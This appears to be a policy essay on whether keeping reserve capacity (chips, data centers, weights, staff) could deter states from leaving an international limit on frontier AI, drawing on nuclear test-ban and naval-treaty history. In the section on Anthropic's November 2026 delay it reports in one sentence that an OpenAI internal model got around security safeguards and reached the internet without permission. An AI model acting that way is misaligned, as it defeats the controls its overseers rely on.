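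Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for Congress, traces how these promises won votes. The Senate leaders of both parties went to see Kennedy, who put his "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter. The letter helped persuade the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, who then persuaded others. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

Kennedy's earlier doubts proved right about the third safeguard. At first the Air Force kept a special wing in New Mexico, with bombers to drop test devices, aircraft equipped as flying laboratories, and others to collect debris. Laboratory staff joined the wing for realistic exercises. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the program lost funding to other programs that needed it. It had effectively expired by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support. In January 1976 President Ford reduced the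 promise of prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it. Underground tests had meanwhile proved far more useful than many people had expected.

Moscow stayed in the treaty even as the United States slowly lost its readiness to test in the atmosphere. If that readiness had been what kept the Soviet Union in, its loss should have tempted Moscow to leave. More likely, neither side had much to gain from atmospheric tests while it could still test underground. The third safeguard mattered mainly in 1963, when it helped win Senate approval of the treaty.

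In 1995 President Clinton used a similar bargain to win his own government's support for a stricter ban. The Defense Department worried that engineers might find a grave fault in an important type of warhead during the following decade, before new laboratory tools were ready to replace testing. If they did, it wanted the right to explode devices with yields of up to 500 tons. The White House thought it had little chance of negotiating this exception. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Clinton chose to seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size and promised that he would be prepared to withdraw if the fault appeared. All the national security agencies then recommended the ban.

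That promise became the last of six safeguards. The others covered a research program to keep warheads reliable without tests, modern laboratories, a basic capability to resume testing, better monitoring of foreign tests, and wider intelligence on other countries' arsenals. So the United States accepted a tighter limit because it had publicly prepared to leave it. However, the trigger Clinton named was an American technical failure, not a rival's exit.

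The second bargain achieved less than the first. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. When the Senate took it up in 1999, senators added the six safeguards without objection, and a leading opponent, Jesse Helms, said he had no problem with them. They then rejected the treaty, 51 to 48. Some opponents believed that only testing could show whether warheads worked, and a promise to remain ready to test did not address that concern. Medalia also noted that a larger package could backfire, because many supporters hoped for eventual nuclear disarmament and might dislike a treaty that came with a permanent commitment to the weapons industry.

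### How ready the United States is to test now

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. In 2002 a panel led by John Foster, the former Livermore director, told Congress that the country would need two to three years to test again, and urged a readiness time of three months to a year. In its stockpile plan for the 2018 fiscal year, the NNSA estimated six to ten months for a simple explosion with many procedures waived, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and about 60 months for a test in support of a new weapon. Even the middle estimate may be optimistic, because in August 2025 Scheber described two-year readiness as something the country had to restore. He wanted Congress to put the money for test preparations in escrow.

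The spread in those figures resembles the experience of 1961. A government can make a political point with a nuclear test that needs only a hole, a device and a crude measurement of yield. Learning something useful from a test takes far longer, so a rival estimating how long its lead would last should use the longer figure.

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of an arms control podcast, pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for such tests and conducts many kinds without a nuclear explosion. They found that later statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify what Trump meant. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under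 discussion would not be nuclear explosions. President Putin nonetheless told his officials to draft proposals for possible Russian test preparations.

Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China fewer than fifty, so a general return to testing would probably teach China more. This is one of the clearer cases in which a rival's ability to resume gives the leading country a reason to stay within a limit.

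The Trump administration has announced no nuclear explosion since the order. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to American allegations that China tests in secret. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large cavity, which muffles the shock. A policy of testing on an equal basis is hard to apply if nobody can be sure whether the other side has tested. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the administration is also pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

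### Fogbank and the knowledge in people's hands

A laboratory can lose a capability even if it keeps its buildings. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons design depends heavily on skills that people learn through practice and from working beside others, and cannot fully write down. Weapons designers they interviewed described the judgment needed to tell when a computer simulation was misleading. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that without new designs and tests, this judgment would be lost as the people who had it retired.

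The first atomic bomb was hard to copy, even with detailed knowledge of its design. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium design from spies, but didn't explode their version until 1949. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain needed more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test. Both countries also had to build reactors and plants for their plutonium, so missing know-how accounts for only part of the time.

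Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, the most numerous American submarine warhead. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the NNSA decided to refurbish the W76 about a decade later, it needed more Fogbank. GAO auditors found in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how the material was made and that almost all the people who understood the process had retired or left. Rebuilding the process delayed the program by at least a year and added about $69 million to the cost.

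After the new plant was running, its workers followed the old process as well as anyone could reconstruct it, but some batches of Fogbank came out wrong. Los Alamos later explained that the old ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed, which modern purification removed. Better records could not have prevented the problem, because the original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

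Engineers recovered from the loss of Fogbank. A subtler danger is that people who keep working during a pause become overconfident. In a passage that the editors of Ogle's book reproduce, Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, recalled in 1985 that the laboratories had certified some untested weapons during the 1958 to 1961 pause. Later tests confirmed some of those designs and exposed faults in others. Thorn was arguing against a test ban, and he didn't say how many had failed. Still, his admission means that even a well-staffed program may misjudge how quickly it could produce something that works.

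The comparison with AI is strongest for the engineers who run very large training runs, and weaker for software, which a developer can copy exactly and run again.

### The naval limits and Japan's exit

The naval treaties lasted much longer than the testing pause and set numerical limits. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The British and American caps were 525,000 tons each and Japan's was 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. In 1930 they extended this ban to the end of 1936 and added limits on smaller warships.

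Old battleships stayed in service, so each navy kept crews and officers who knew how to use them, but Britain lost some of its capacity to build new ones. It built only two battleships during the holiday, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, and finished both in 1927. Heavy armor plate and large naval guns had no civilian market, so some British manufacturers closed and others merged. When Britain rearmed in the later 1930s, its steelworks could not make enough armor, and the Admiralty ordered thousands of tons from Czechoslovakia. Gun turrets were also a bottleneck, so to get one more battleship quickly, the navy designed the *Vanguard* around four turrets it had removed from two older ships in the 1920s and stored. The shipyards gave priority to other war work, and the *Vanguard* entered service in 1946, after the war.

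A party could leave the treaty at the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and one party's notice would end the treaty for all. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight international agreements, including this one, and finds that none defines the conditions under which its limits would have served their purpose and could end. The agreements mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

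The United States had already started to rebuild its navy, which it had let fall well below the treaty limits. In March 1934, Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorized enough new ships to reach those limits, about a hundred by 1942. This was nine months before Japan gave notice, so the act was not a response to Japan's exit. It provided no money, and Congress had to approve funding each year. But it gave shipyards a reason to hire and designers ships to work on while the limits were still in force. Officers in Tokyo who already disliked the ratio could cite the act as proof that the Americans were arming.

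Once the treaty expired, no party got far ahead in battleships. Britain laid down the *King George V* on January 1, 1937, the first day it could. The United States laid down the *North Carolina* that October, eight days before Japan started the *Yamato*. The *North Carolina* joined the fleet in April 1941 and the *Yamato* in December. The *Yamato* was much more powerful, because Japan had used the notice period to secretly design a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

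Over a longer race, the United States could clearly build faster than Japan. In 1937 it made roughly nine times as much steel. Between the end of 1942 and the end of the war, it commissioned 17 large aircraft carriers of a single class, while Japan commissioned a handful of new fleet carriers.

Japanese leaders understood this. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who negotiated the Washington treaty for Japan, had accepted the lower ratio because he thought Japan could not afford a building race, let alone a war, with the United States. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, similarly argued for keeping the limits because they held back the Americans more than the Japanese. Yamamoto and those who agreed with him lost to opponents who considered the ratio humiliating and dangerous. Some of these opponents doubted that the Americans would pay for the fleet they were able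 to build. For most of the 1920s and early 1930s, the Americans had not even built up to the treaty limits.

Japan planned the *Yamato* to offset America's greater industrial capacity. American warships had to fit through the Panama Canal, and Japanese planners expected the United States to need years to match a battleship with 18-inch guns. Japan therefore left the naval limits hoping for a temporary lead in quality, knowing it would lose on quantity. In July 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners then calculated that their fleet would be about 70 percent of America's at the end of 1941 and 30 percent by 1944, which made American building capacity an argument for fighting soon.

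### Deterrence and insurance compared

The other side's ability to resume did not stop the Soviet Union or Japan from leaving. But both cases were selected because a party left, so they cannot show how often such readiness prevents an exit. A government that considers leaving an agreement but stays because of its rival's industrial capacity seldom leaves a record of that decision.

The two failures had different causes. In 1961 the United States had maintained the wrong capability. It could quickly conduct small underground tests, but the Soviet Union stood to gain from large atmospheric tests, and the United States had disbanded its organization for those two months earlier. Washington also tried to hide its preparations, and a reserve cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. A visible, working Pacific test force might have changed Soviet calculations, though Khrushchev had other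 reasons to resume testing, including the Berlin crisis. In the naval case, Japan knew the strength of American industry but doubted that the United States would use it in time, which was reasonable given the evidence of the 1920s. This case is harder for believers in deterrence because the larger reserve was real and known, and the people who understood it best were overruled.

Both reserves worked as insurance. The United States fired its first underground test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption because its testers had stayed employed on related projects, and it completed a large atmospheric series in 1962. The months between did the country no obvious harm. Bradbury and a Los Alamos colleague, Carson Mark, had told the White House in July 1961 that they saw no strong military urgency to resume testing, and the Soviet series did not overturn the balance of power. In the naval case,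 American shipyards took years to produce a decisive fleet, and by then Japan had conquered much of Southeast Asia, though the United States survived the delay because it was large and far away.

Slow technology helped the countries responding to each exit. A battleship took about four years to build, and a tested bomb still had to be turned into a weapon troops could use. Japan's two years of notice also gave the other naval powers time to draw up plans. For an AI limit, Finke recommends only four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data center. The United States took almost twice that long to resume atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962, even though its scientists had all done it before.

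## What reserve capacity for AI consists of

A state that left an AI limit would need chips, a building with enough electricity, training code and people who know how to run it, much as the United States had to assemble a fleet of ships and planes to resume atmospheric nuclear testing in 1962. With all of these in place, the state could finish a very large training run in about a month, but assembling whatever it had not kept could take much longer. Unlike spare warheads, much of an AI reserve can earn money while the limit is in force.

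### The length of a training run

The time a run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the useful operations its chips perform each second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At an assumed 40 percent of their peak rate, a hundred thousand H100s perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^19, useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations takes them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

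A hundred thousand chips are a small part of the world's supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated that data centers held about 20 million AI chips in mid-2026, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter of press excerpts on the chip industry. The shares below are approximate because AI companies disclose too little for anyone to measure the total well, and because the estimate counts faster and slower chips together.

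| Chips | Share of world stock | 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI cap) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

The bottom row is the least realistic, because a million chips would probably be spread across several sites and lose more time exchanging data. However, the times that Scher and colleagues give for the H100 imply that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second after such losses. At that rate, every run in the table would take 40% as long.

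China could also do this with a fraction of its chips. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had the equivalent of 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or those they use abroad. A tenth of that stock could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 25 days.

A run of that size is larger than many leading models have needed. In early December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Many of the models took "considerably less", according to a line quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, the figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to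 solve problems and act as an assistant. One reader, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having taken more.

A model that needed 3 × 10^25 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about nine days, or 10,000 chips for about three months. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended since June that regulators of large developers use a threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^26. Ten thousand chips would reach that threshold in about a month.

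These times cover only the computation. Before a large run, engineers also assemble data and test their methods on smaller models, and afterwards they have to find out what the new model can do. A capability forbidden by an agreement may also be far beyond any 2026 model, and nobody knows how many operations reaching it would take.

### The parts of a reserve

Nobody has timed a restart after an AI limit, so most of the conversion times below are rough judgments. The times for new buildings and factories are based on actual or planned construction.

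| Component | Time to convert to restricted work | How it loses value | Visibility to a rival | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | Hours to weeks, depending on the network | Wear and newer designs, though revenue pays for replacements | Easy to count, but a change of use is hard to see | Heavy |
| Stored chips | Days if installed, months if in crates | Newer designs, missing spare parts | Easy to seal and count, and a restart draws power | None |
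| Data-center buildings with power | Days to weeks if equipped, 4 to 12 months or more if new | Ageing equipment, loss of the grid connection | High | Any large-scale computing |
| Chip factories | Months from a working line, years if new | Departing staff and suppliers | High for buildings, lower for output | Phones, computers, cars |
| Model weights and training code | Minutes to days | Little decay, but newer methods and hardware overtake them | Very low | Existing AI services |
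| Staff | Days to weeks if still in the field | Fading skills, departures | Low | AI products and safety work |
| Permitted research | Immediate, though methods need testing at scale | Results that fail in larger models | Low unless published | Better and cheaper models |

A state that wants to restart AI development has to wait for whichever missing component takes longest to obtain. For example, a government with stored chips but no powered data center has to wait until it has one.

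### Chips at work and chips in storage

A hundred thousand chips that serve commercial customers are already a reserve, whatever their owner intends, whereas a stored warhead has no use except as a reserve. A government can therefore hedge without declaring it by letting its data-center industry grow, and its officials could sincerely deny that they are hedging.

This also makes the reserve hard to give up. A state can dismantle surplus warheads without disrupting daily life, but scrapping AI chips would take away a service that more than a billion people were using by December 2026. The MIRI draft leaves most chips running for this reason. Under such a limit, whoever already had the most chips would have the largest reserve. Bernstein Research put China's AI computing power in 2025 at about 14 percent of America's, so the United States would start with roughly seven times as much, even if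 neither government had chosen to build a reserve.

To convert working chips to training, an operator has to take them away from customers, load the training code and connect them with a network fast enough for them to train together. If the cluster still has the fast network it used to train earlier models, this might take hours or days. If inspectors have required slow connections, the operator has to install new cables and switches first, which probably takes weeks. Customers might notice very little, because a month-long run on 100,000 chips would occupy about half a percent of the world's stock.

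AI companies already routinely switch chips between serving customers and research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. An AI limit could require every party to publish these figures. They would reveal a gradual shift toward training, but a government that had decided to leave could stop publishing them. Outsiders would then have little evidence of a shift without an inspector on site, because the chips draw a lot of power in either use and a satellite or an electricity meter wouldn't show much.

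Stored chips, by contrast, are easy to monitor but expensive to keep. Inspectors can count them once, seal the doors and check the seals, and a hall that starts drawing power again is conspicuous. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a reserve of 100,000 ties up roughly $3.1 billion in hardware that earns nothing. Newer designs also overtake it. If the world's stock grows tenfold by the end of 2028, as Epoch AI's trend implies, the reserve's share of that stock will fall from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent.

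A purely selfish hedger would therefore keep its chips in use, where they stay modern, pay for themselves and give a rival little warning. The case for storing them rests on the other side's need for warning, which is the basis of AI 2040's proposal that each side keep an agreed stock in cold storage.

### Buildings and factories

Chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling, which a state cannot restore quickly once it has let its data centers close. Finke, drawing on Epoch AI's data, writes that the fastest completed frontier data center took around four months to build. The shortest planned construction time for a site that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12 months. These are the fastest cases, so most builders would take longer.

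A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts. Even after allowing for cooling, a gigawatt could run more than half a million H100s, and half a million would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days. Constructing the building would take about a year. A hedger that can afford only part of a reserve should therefore probably keep the powered hall, as long as it can get chips quickly from elsewhere. The hall can be used for other computing in the meantime, but servers for ordinary websites need much less power and cooling per rack, so a hall refitted for them would need refitting again for AI chips.

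Finke also warns that construction may get faster, especially for the smallest data centers that an agreement restricts. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 10,000 chips running for a month, so the site can draw far less than a gigawatt.

Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Even in a working factory, a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, spends about three months or more in production. A factory therefore can't help in responding to an exit that will be over in two months, but it matters in a longer contest, or after an agreement under which both sides have destroyed their chips.

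China is building this kind of capacity for commercial and strategic reasons unrelated to an AI limit. According to Wall Street Journal reporting excerpted by Chip Briefing, Huawei expected to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. At that rate, it would ship 100,000 every 24 days. Chinese chip makers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers from roughly 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Huawei's best chip has about a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's, but the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model comparable to Google's flagship using only Chinese chips.

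AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which is made in other factories. The historian Chris Miller observed in the Financial Times that CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, still produced mostly ordinary memory. An inspector who counted only processor factories would therefore overestimate how fast China could restock AI chips. The production lines for AI processors can also make processors for phones and laptops, so a government has a good civilian reason to keep them open and their engineers employed.

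### Weights, code and permitted research

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips months, but the trained weights fit on a few storage drives, and an operator can load them in minutes. The weights do not decay, and satellites cannot detect them. The training code is nearly as durable, although engineers have to adapt it when the chips or underlying software change.

Weights can also shorten a later run. Developers routinely save a run's intermediate results so that they can continue after a hardware failure. If a limit took effect when a run of 10^26 operations was 90 percent complete, the developer could legally store the unfinished model if the agreement didn't cover it. After an exit, 100,000 chips could finish the run in less than three days. It would be sensible for any limit to require a declaration of unfinished models, but inspectors would find it very hard to prove that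 the list was complete.

A rival that steals the weights acquires this part of the reserve without paying for the training. A lagging state can start from the stolen model, so the other side's poor security shortens its breakout time.

How much a research program adds to reserve capacity depends on what the agreement permits. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods, but a plain cap on compute would leave that research legal. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains in ability to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网, so a party that kept doing this research below the cap could leave the agreement with better methods than it had at the start. It could also prepare training data, which takes few chips. Finke warns that developers could spend the time preparing in this way if a limit has a fixed end date and they are confident that nobody will renew it.

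Small experiments can mislead, however, because many improvements do little for small models, or even make them worse, and help only large ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example about "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each input. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory confined to small runs would see only the smaller gain and might drop the idea.

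Davidson thinks this problem is minor for AI companies now, given how they probably measure their progress. It could be more serious under a cap, because developers could not keep testing their methods at larger scale. After an exit, they would have to spend part of the first weeks finding out which of their ideas still worked. American weapons designers had a similar surprise when they resumed testing after the 1958 to 1961 pause and tried the designs they had certified during it.

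### Staff, and AI as staff

Engineers who work on AI products or safety can return to a restricted project within days. Those who have left for other industries take longer, and some never return. Nuclear laboratories lost know-how as people retired, and the skills needed to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips could fade in the same way. Keeping chips in use also helps preserve some of these skills, because staff practice them when they run a large AI service for customers.

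AI systems that do research could replace part of this staff. A stored model can't be lost to retirement or another job, and an operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. The weights would then provide research capacity as well as being the product. Running the copies takes chips, but a state that is still preparing a large training run may have some to spare.

By late 2026 the substitution had clearly begun. That autumn, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that AI could not yet build its own successor without human intervention. A hedging state would therefore still need experienced people, though perhaps fewer. It would also need electricians and network technicians,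 whom a language model cannot replace.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many fewer people a laboratory needs when AI models do some of its work. The evaluation group METR studied the question with unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If a friendly evaluator can publish so little, a rival government would struggle to estimate how much of a laboratory's work its stored models could do.

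This makes inspection harder. The MIRI draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban. Inspectors can ask where a hundred engineers have gone, and one of the engineers may talk. If a model that normally serves customers were switched to forbidden research, the only comparable evidence would be computer logs, which its owner controls.

Old weights are only a partial substitute. A model stored for five years would have no information about chips and software developed in that time until someone gave it the manuals. It also could not supply knowledge that nobody had ever recorded, such as the fact that Fogbank depended on an impurity to work.

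### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

A recent corporate delay shows how much capacity can stay active during a pause. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it. By contrast, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

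Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and kept serving customers with its existing models. Constantin reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that improve its models' abilities to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, were moving at the time of the announcement. They still worked at the same company on the same kind of system, and could presumably return quickly. Anthropic had stopped one activity that an AI limit would restrict, but had kept every component of its reserve.

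Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated that the pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They got this figure by simulating AI progress on the assumption that research and development did not stop. In the simulation, each day of postponed pretraining set progress back by one to two hours. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

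The likely explanation is that researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the postponed run starts from a better position. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a related effect when they used the group's latest model to examine a rule that developers must wait before using each new frontier AI model for research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were modest because researchers carried on with the best AI model they already had, which was only slightly behind.

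All these numbers depend on a model of a process nobody has observed to the end, and Lifland's group favors much stricter limits than Anthropic does. Still, the direction of the result is plausible. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring a commercial race, in which a late product loses customers, while a rival worried about breakout would care more about the two or three days.

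A six-week pause with a planned restart is close to the easiest kind to recover from. A limit lasting years would erode more capacity. Staff would leave, large-scale practice would lapse, and a ban on research would stop the improvements that kept the effect of the delay so small.

It was also hard to verify from outside. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, expected that someone inside would expose a fake pause. A foreign government would have much the same difficulty verifying a pause, and would have fewer contacts on the staff.

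## The argument that readiness to resume deters exit

A reserve helps its owner catch up after a rival leaves. The more ambitious case for hedging is that the rival then never leaves, because a government that expects the other side to resume quickly has little to gain by going first. The argument has five premises:

1. A rival that leaves does so to gain a lead.
2. Reserve capacity on the other side shrinks that lead.
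3. The rival can see the reserve.
4. The rival believes that its owner would use it.
5. The rival prefers living under the limits to running a close race.

If one of these claims is false, the reserve may fail to deter exit, though it might still be useful to its owner. Simple arithmetic supports the claim that a reserve shrinks the lead. The evidence for the other claims comes mostly from nuclear and naval history.

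### The size of the lead

The party that leaves reaches the forbidden capability after its breakout time. The party that stayed in reaches it after its response delay plus its reconstitution time. The difference is the leaver's lead:

lead = response delay + reconstitution time − the rival's breakout time

Suppose B leaves with a breakout time of six months, and A takes two months to notice and decide. If A has sold its chips and needs 18 months to reconstitute, B has the forbidden model to itself for 2 + 18 − 6 = 14 months. If A has kept a reserve and needs only six months, B's lead is two months. The table adds two variations, with all times in months. A negative lead means A has the model first.

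| Case | Response delay | Reconstitution time | B's breakout time | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no reserve | 2 | 18 | 6 | 14 |
| A has a reserve | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| A has a reserve but takes two years to decide | 24 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| A has a reserve and B is slow | 2 | 6 | 10 | −2 |

A slow decision can do more harm than a missing reserve. In the third case, A has everything it needs but takes two years to decide, and it does worse than a government that kept no reserve but decided in two months. A two-year delay is plausible, given how long Washington kept to the New START limit after Russia suspended its participation.

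The example is one-sided, since B's breakout time depends on what B has kept, and B could respond to A's reserve by building its own. The formula also doesn't measure the value of a one-month lead. If the forbidden AI could speed up further AI research, B might turn a two-month lead into a permanent one. The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical about the value of a lead. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, he argues that even a state with huge advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a short lead over a nuclear power should tempt few governments. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a leader who expects a two-month lead to be decisive may exit to gain it.

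A treaty can shrink the lead by requiring notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four months. If B observes the limits until the notice runs out, A can spend the first two months deciding and the next two on lawful preparations, such as laying cables and calling engineers back. When B starts, A needs only four more months, so it finishes two months before B. If A had no reserve, the same notice would cut B's lead from 14 months to ten.

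B can also prepare during the notice period. If lawful preparation saves B two months as well, A finishes at the same time as B if it has a reserve and 12 months behind if it doesn't. Notice therefore helps most when the agreement bans the departing party from preparing, but such a ban is hard to enforce. Japan, for example, designed the *Yamato* in secret during its two years' notice. Notice also doesn't help against a party that locks out the inspectors and starts work the same day.

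The arithmetic matters only if the rival wants a lead. Japan in 1934 and the Soviet Union in 1961 fit this description fairly well, but governments also abandon restraint for other reasons. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) gives the example of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korean leaders probably expected the test to make South Korea more interested in building its own bomb. They went ahead because they were more worried about American nuclear weapons, and nothing South Korea promised could change that. Under an AI limit between two countries, B might leave because a developer in a third country was about to overtake both, and A's reserve would have little effect on that decision.

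### Denial, punishment and insurance

Political scientists distinguish two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial makes an unwanted action unlikely to succeed. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, so that a German invasion would fail. Deterrence by punishment makes the consequences worse for whoever takes the action, usually by threatening retaliation.

A reserve that eliminated B's lead would deter by denial, because B would gain no advantage by leaving. Sanctions or a ban on selling chips to B would be punishment. A's restart could deter in both ways, because it would take away B's lead and put B in a race in which each side is tempted to neglect safety, which B may dread even apart from losing its lead.

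Insurance limits A's losses once deterrence has failed, and it works whether or not B knew about the reserve. The Nevada test tunnels were insurance of this kind in 1961, so a reserve's good performance after an exit is no evidence that reserves prevent exits. In the example above, cutting B's lead from 14 months to two is very good insurance but incomplete denial, because B still comes out ahead.

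Deterrence of either kind also requires B to believe that A will keep to the limits as long as B does. Otherwise B might as well leave first. Fuhrmann quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the assurance "And if you stop I won't."

A larger reserve makes a country's threat to resume if its rival exits more credible, but it also makes the country's promise to hold back if the rival complies less credible. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, describes the same trade-off among countries that threatened to build a bomb to win concessions from Washington. They did best in a "sweet spot" between too little nuclear capability and too much. Once a country can both make the material for a bomb and turn it into a weapon, others tend to assume that it will build one whatever they offer, so they lose their reason to make concessions.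 Fuhrmann is more optimistic and thinks that even a very capable country can reassure others, for example by joining treaties and avoiding work that has no civilian purpose, such as preparing a test site.

### Weaponless deterrence and virtual arsenals

The idea that a capacity to rebuild could deter comes from the debate over nuclear disarmament. Opponents of abolition had long pointed out that nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb, so a country that broke its word in a disarmed world might dominate everyone else. The American writer Jonathan Schell tried to use this fact to support abolition. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to make them again. An aggressor would have no reason to begin, because it would know that its victim could rearm and strike back. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence" and compared it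 to two chess players gaining enough experience to stop four moves before checkmate instead of two.

Schell measured a disarming world's distance from annihilation in time, as Roy McFarlane's 1984 review of *The Abolition* explains. If countries take their warheads off their launchers, the distance is the time needed to put them back. If they take the warheads apart, it grows to months or years. A country would need the same time to recover its old arsenal, and Schell offered governments this ability to rearm as a way out if disarmament broke down. Reconstitution time is the equivalent interval for an AI limit. McFarlane supported disarmament but disliked basing it on deterrence, and he had no faith in Schell's suggestion that fear of international shame would also stop countries from cheating.

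After the Cold War, the defense analyst Michael Mazarr took up the idea in an article, *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995), and in a book he edited, *Nuclear weapons in a transformed world* (1997). A virtual arsenal consists of the parts, factories and people from which a country could assemble nuclear weapons. Mazarr thought a world of such arsenals offered "enormous potential" for reducing nuclear danger, but he admitted the analysis was still too rudimentary to settle the matter.

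Most strategists who responded were unconvinced. Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz did not believe that the ability to build weapons could alone deter serious threats, and like Schelling before him, he feared a scramble to rearm. Michael Quinlan, formerly of the British defense ministry, objected that a leader would have to look past the enemy's present weakness to the weapons it might build later. He thought it would be imprudent to count on such "world-wide and long-sighted wisdom".

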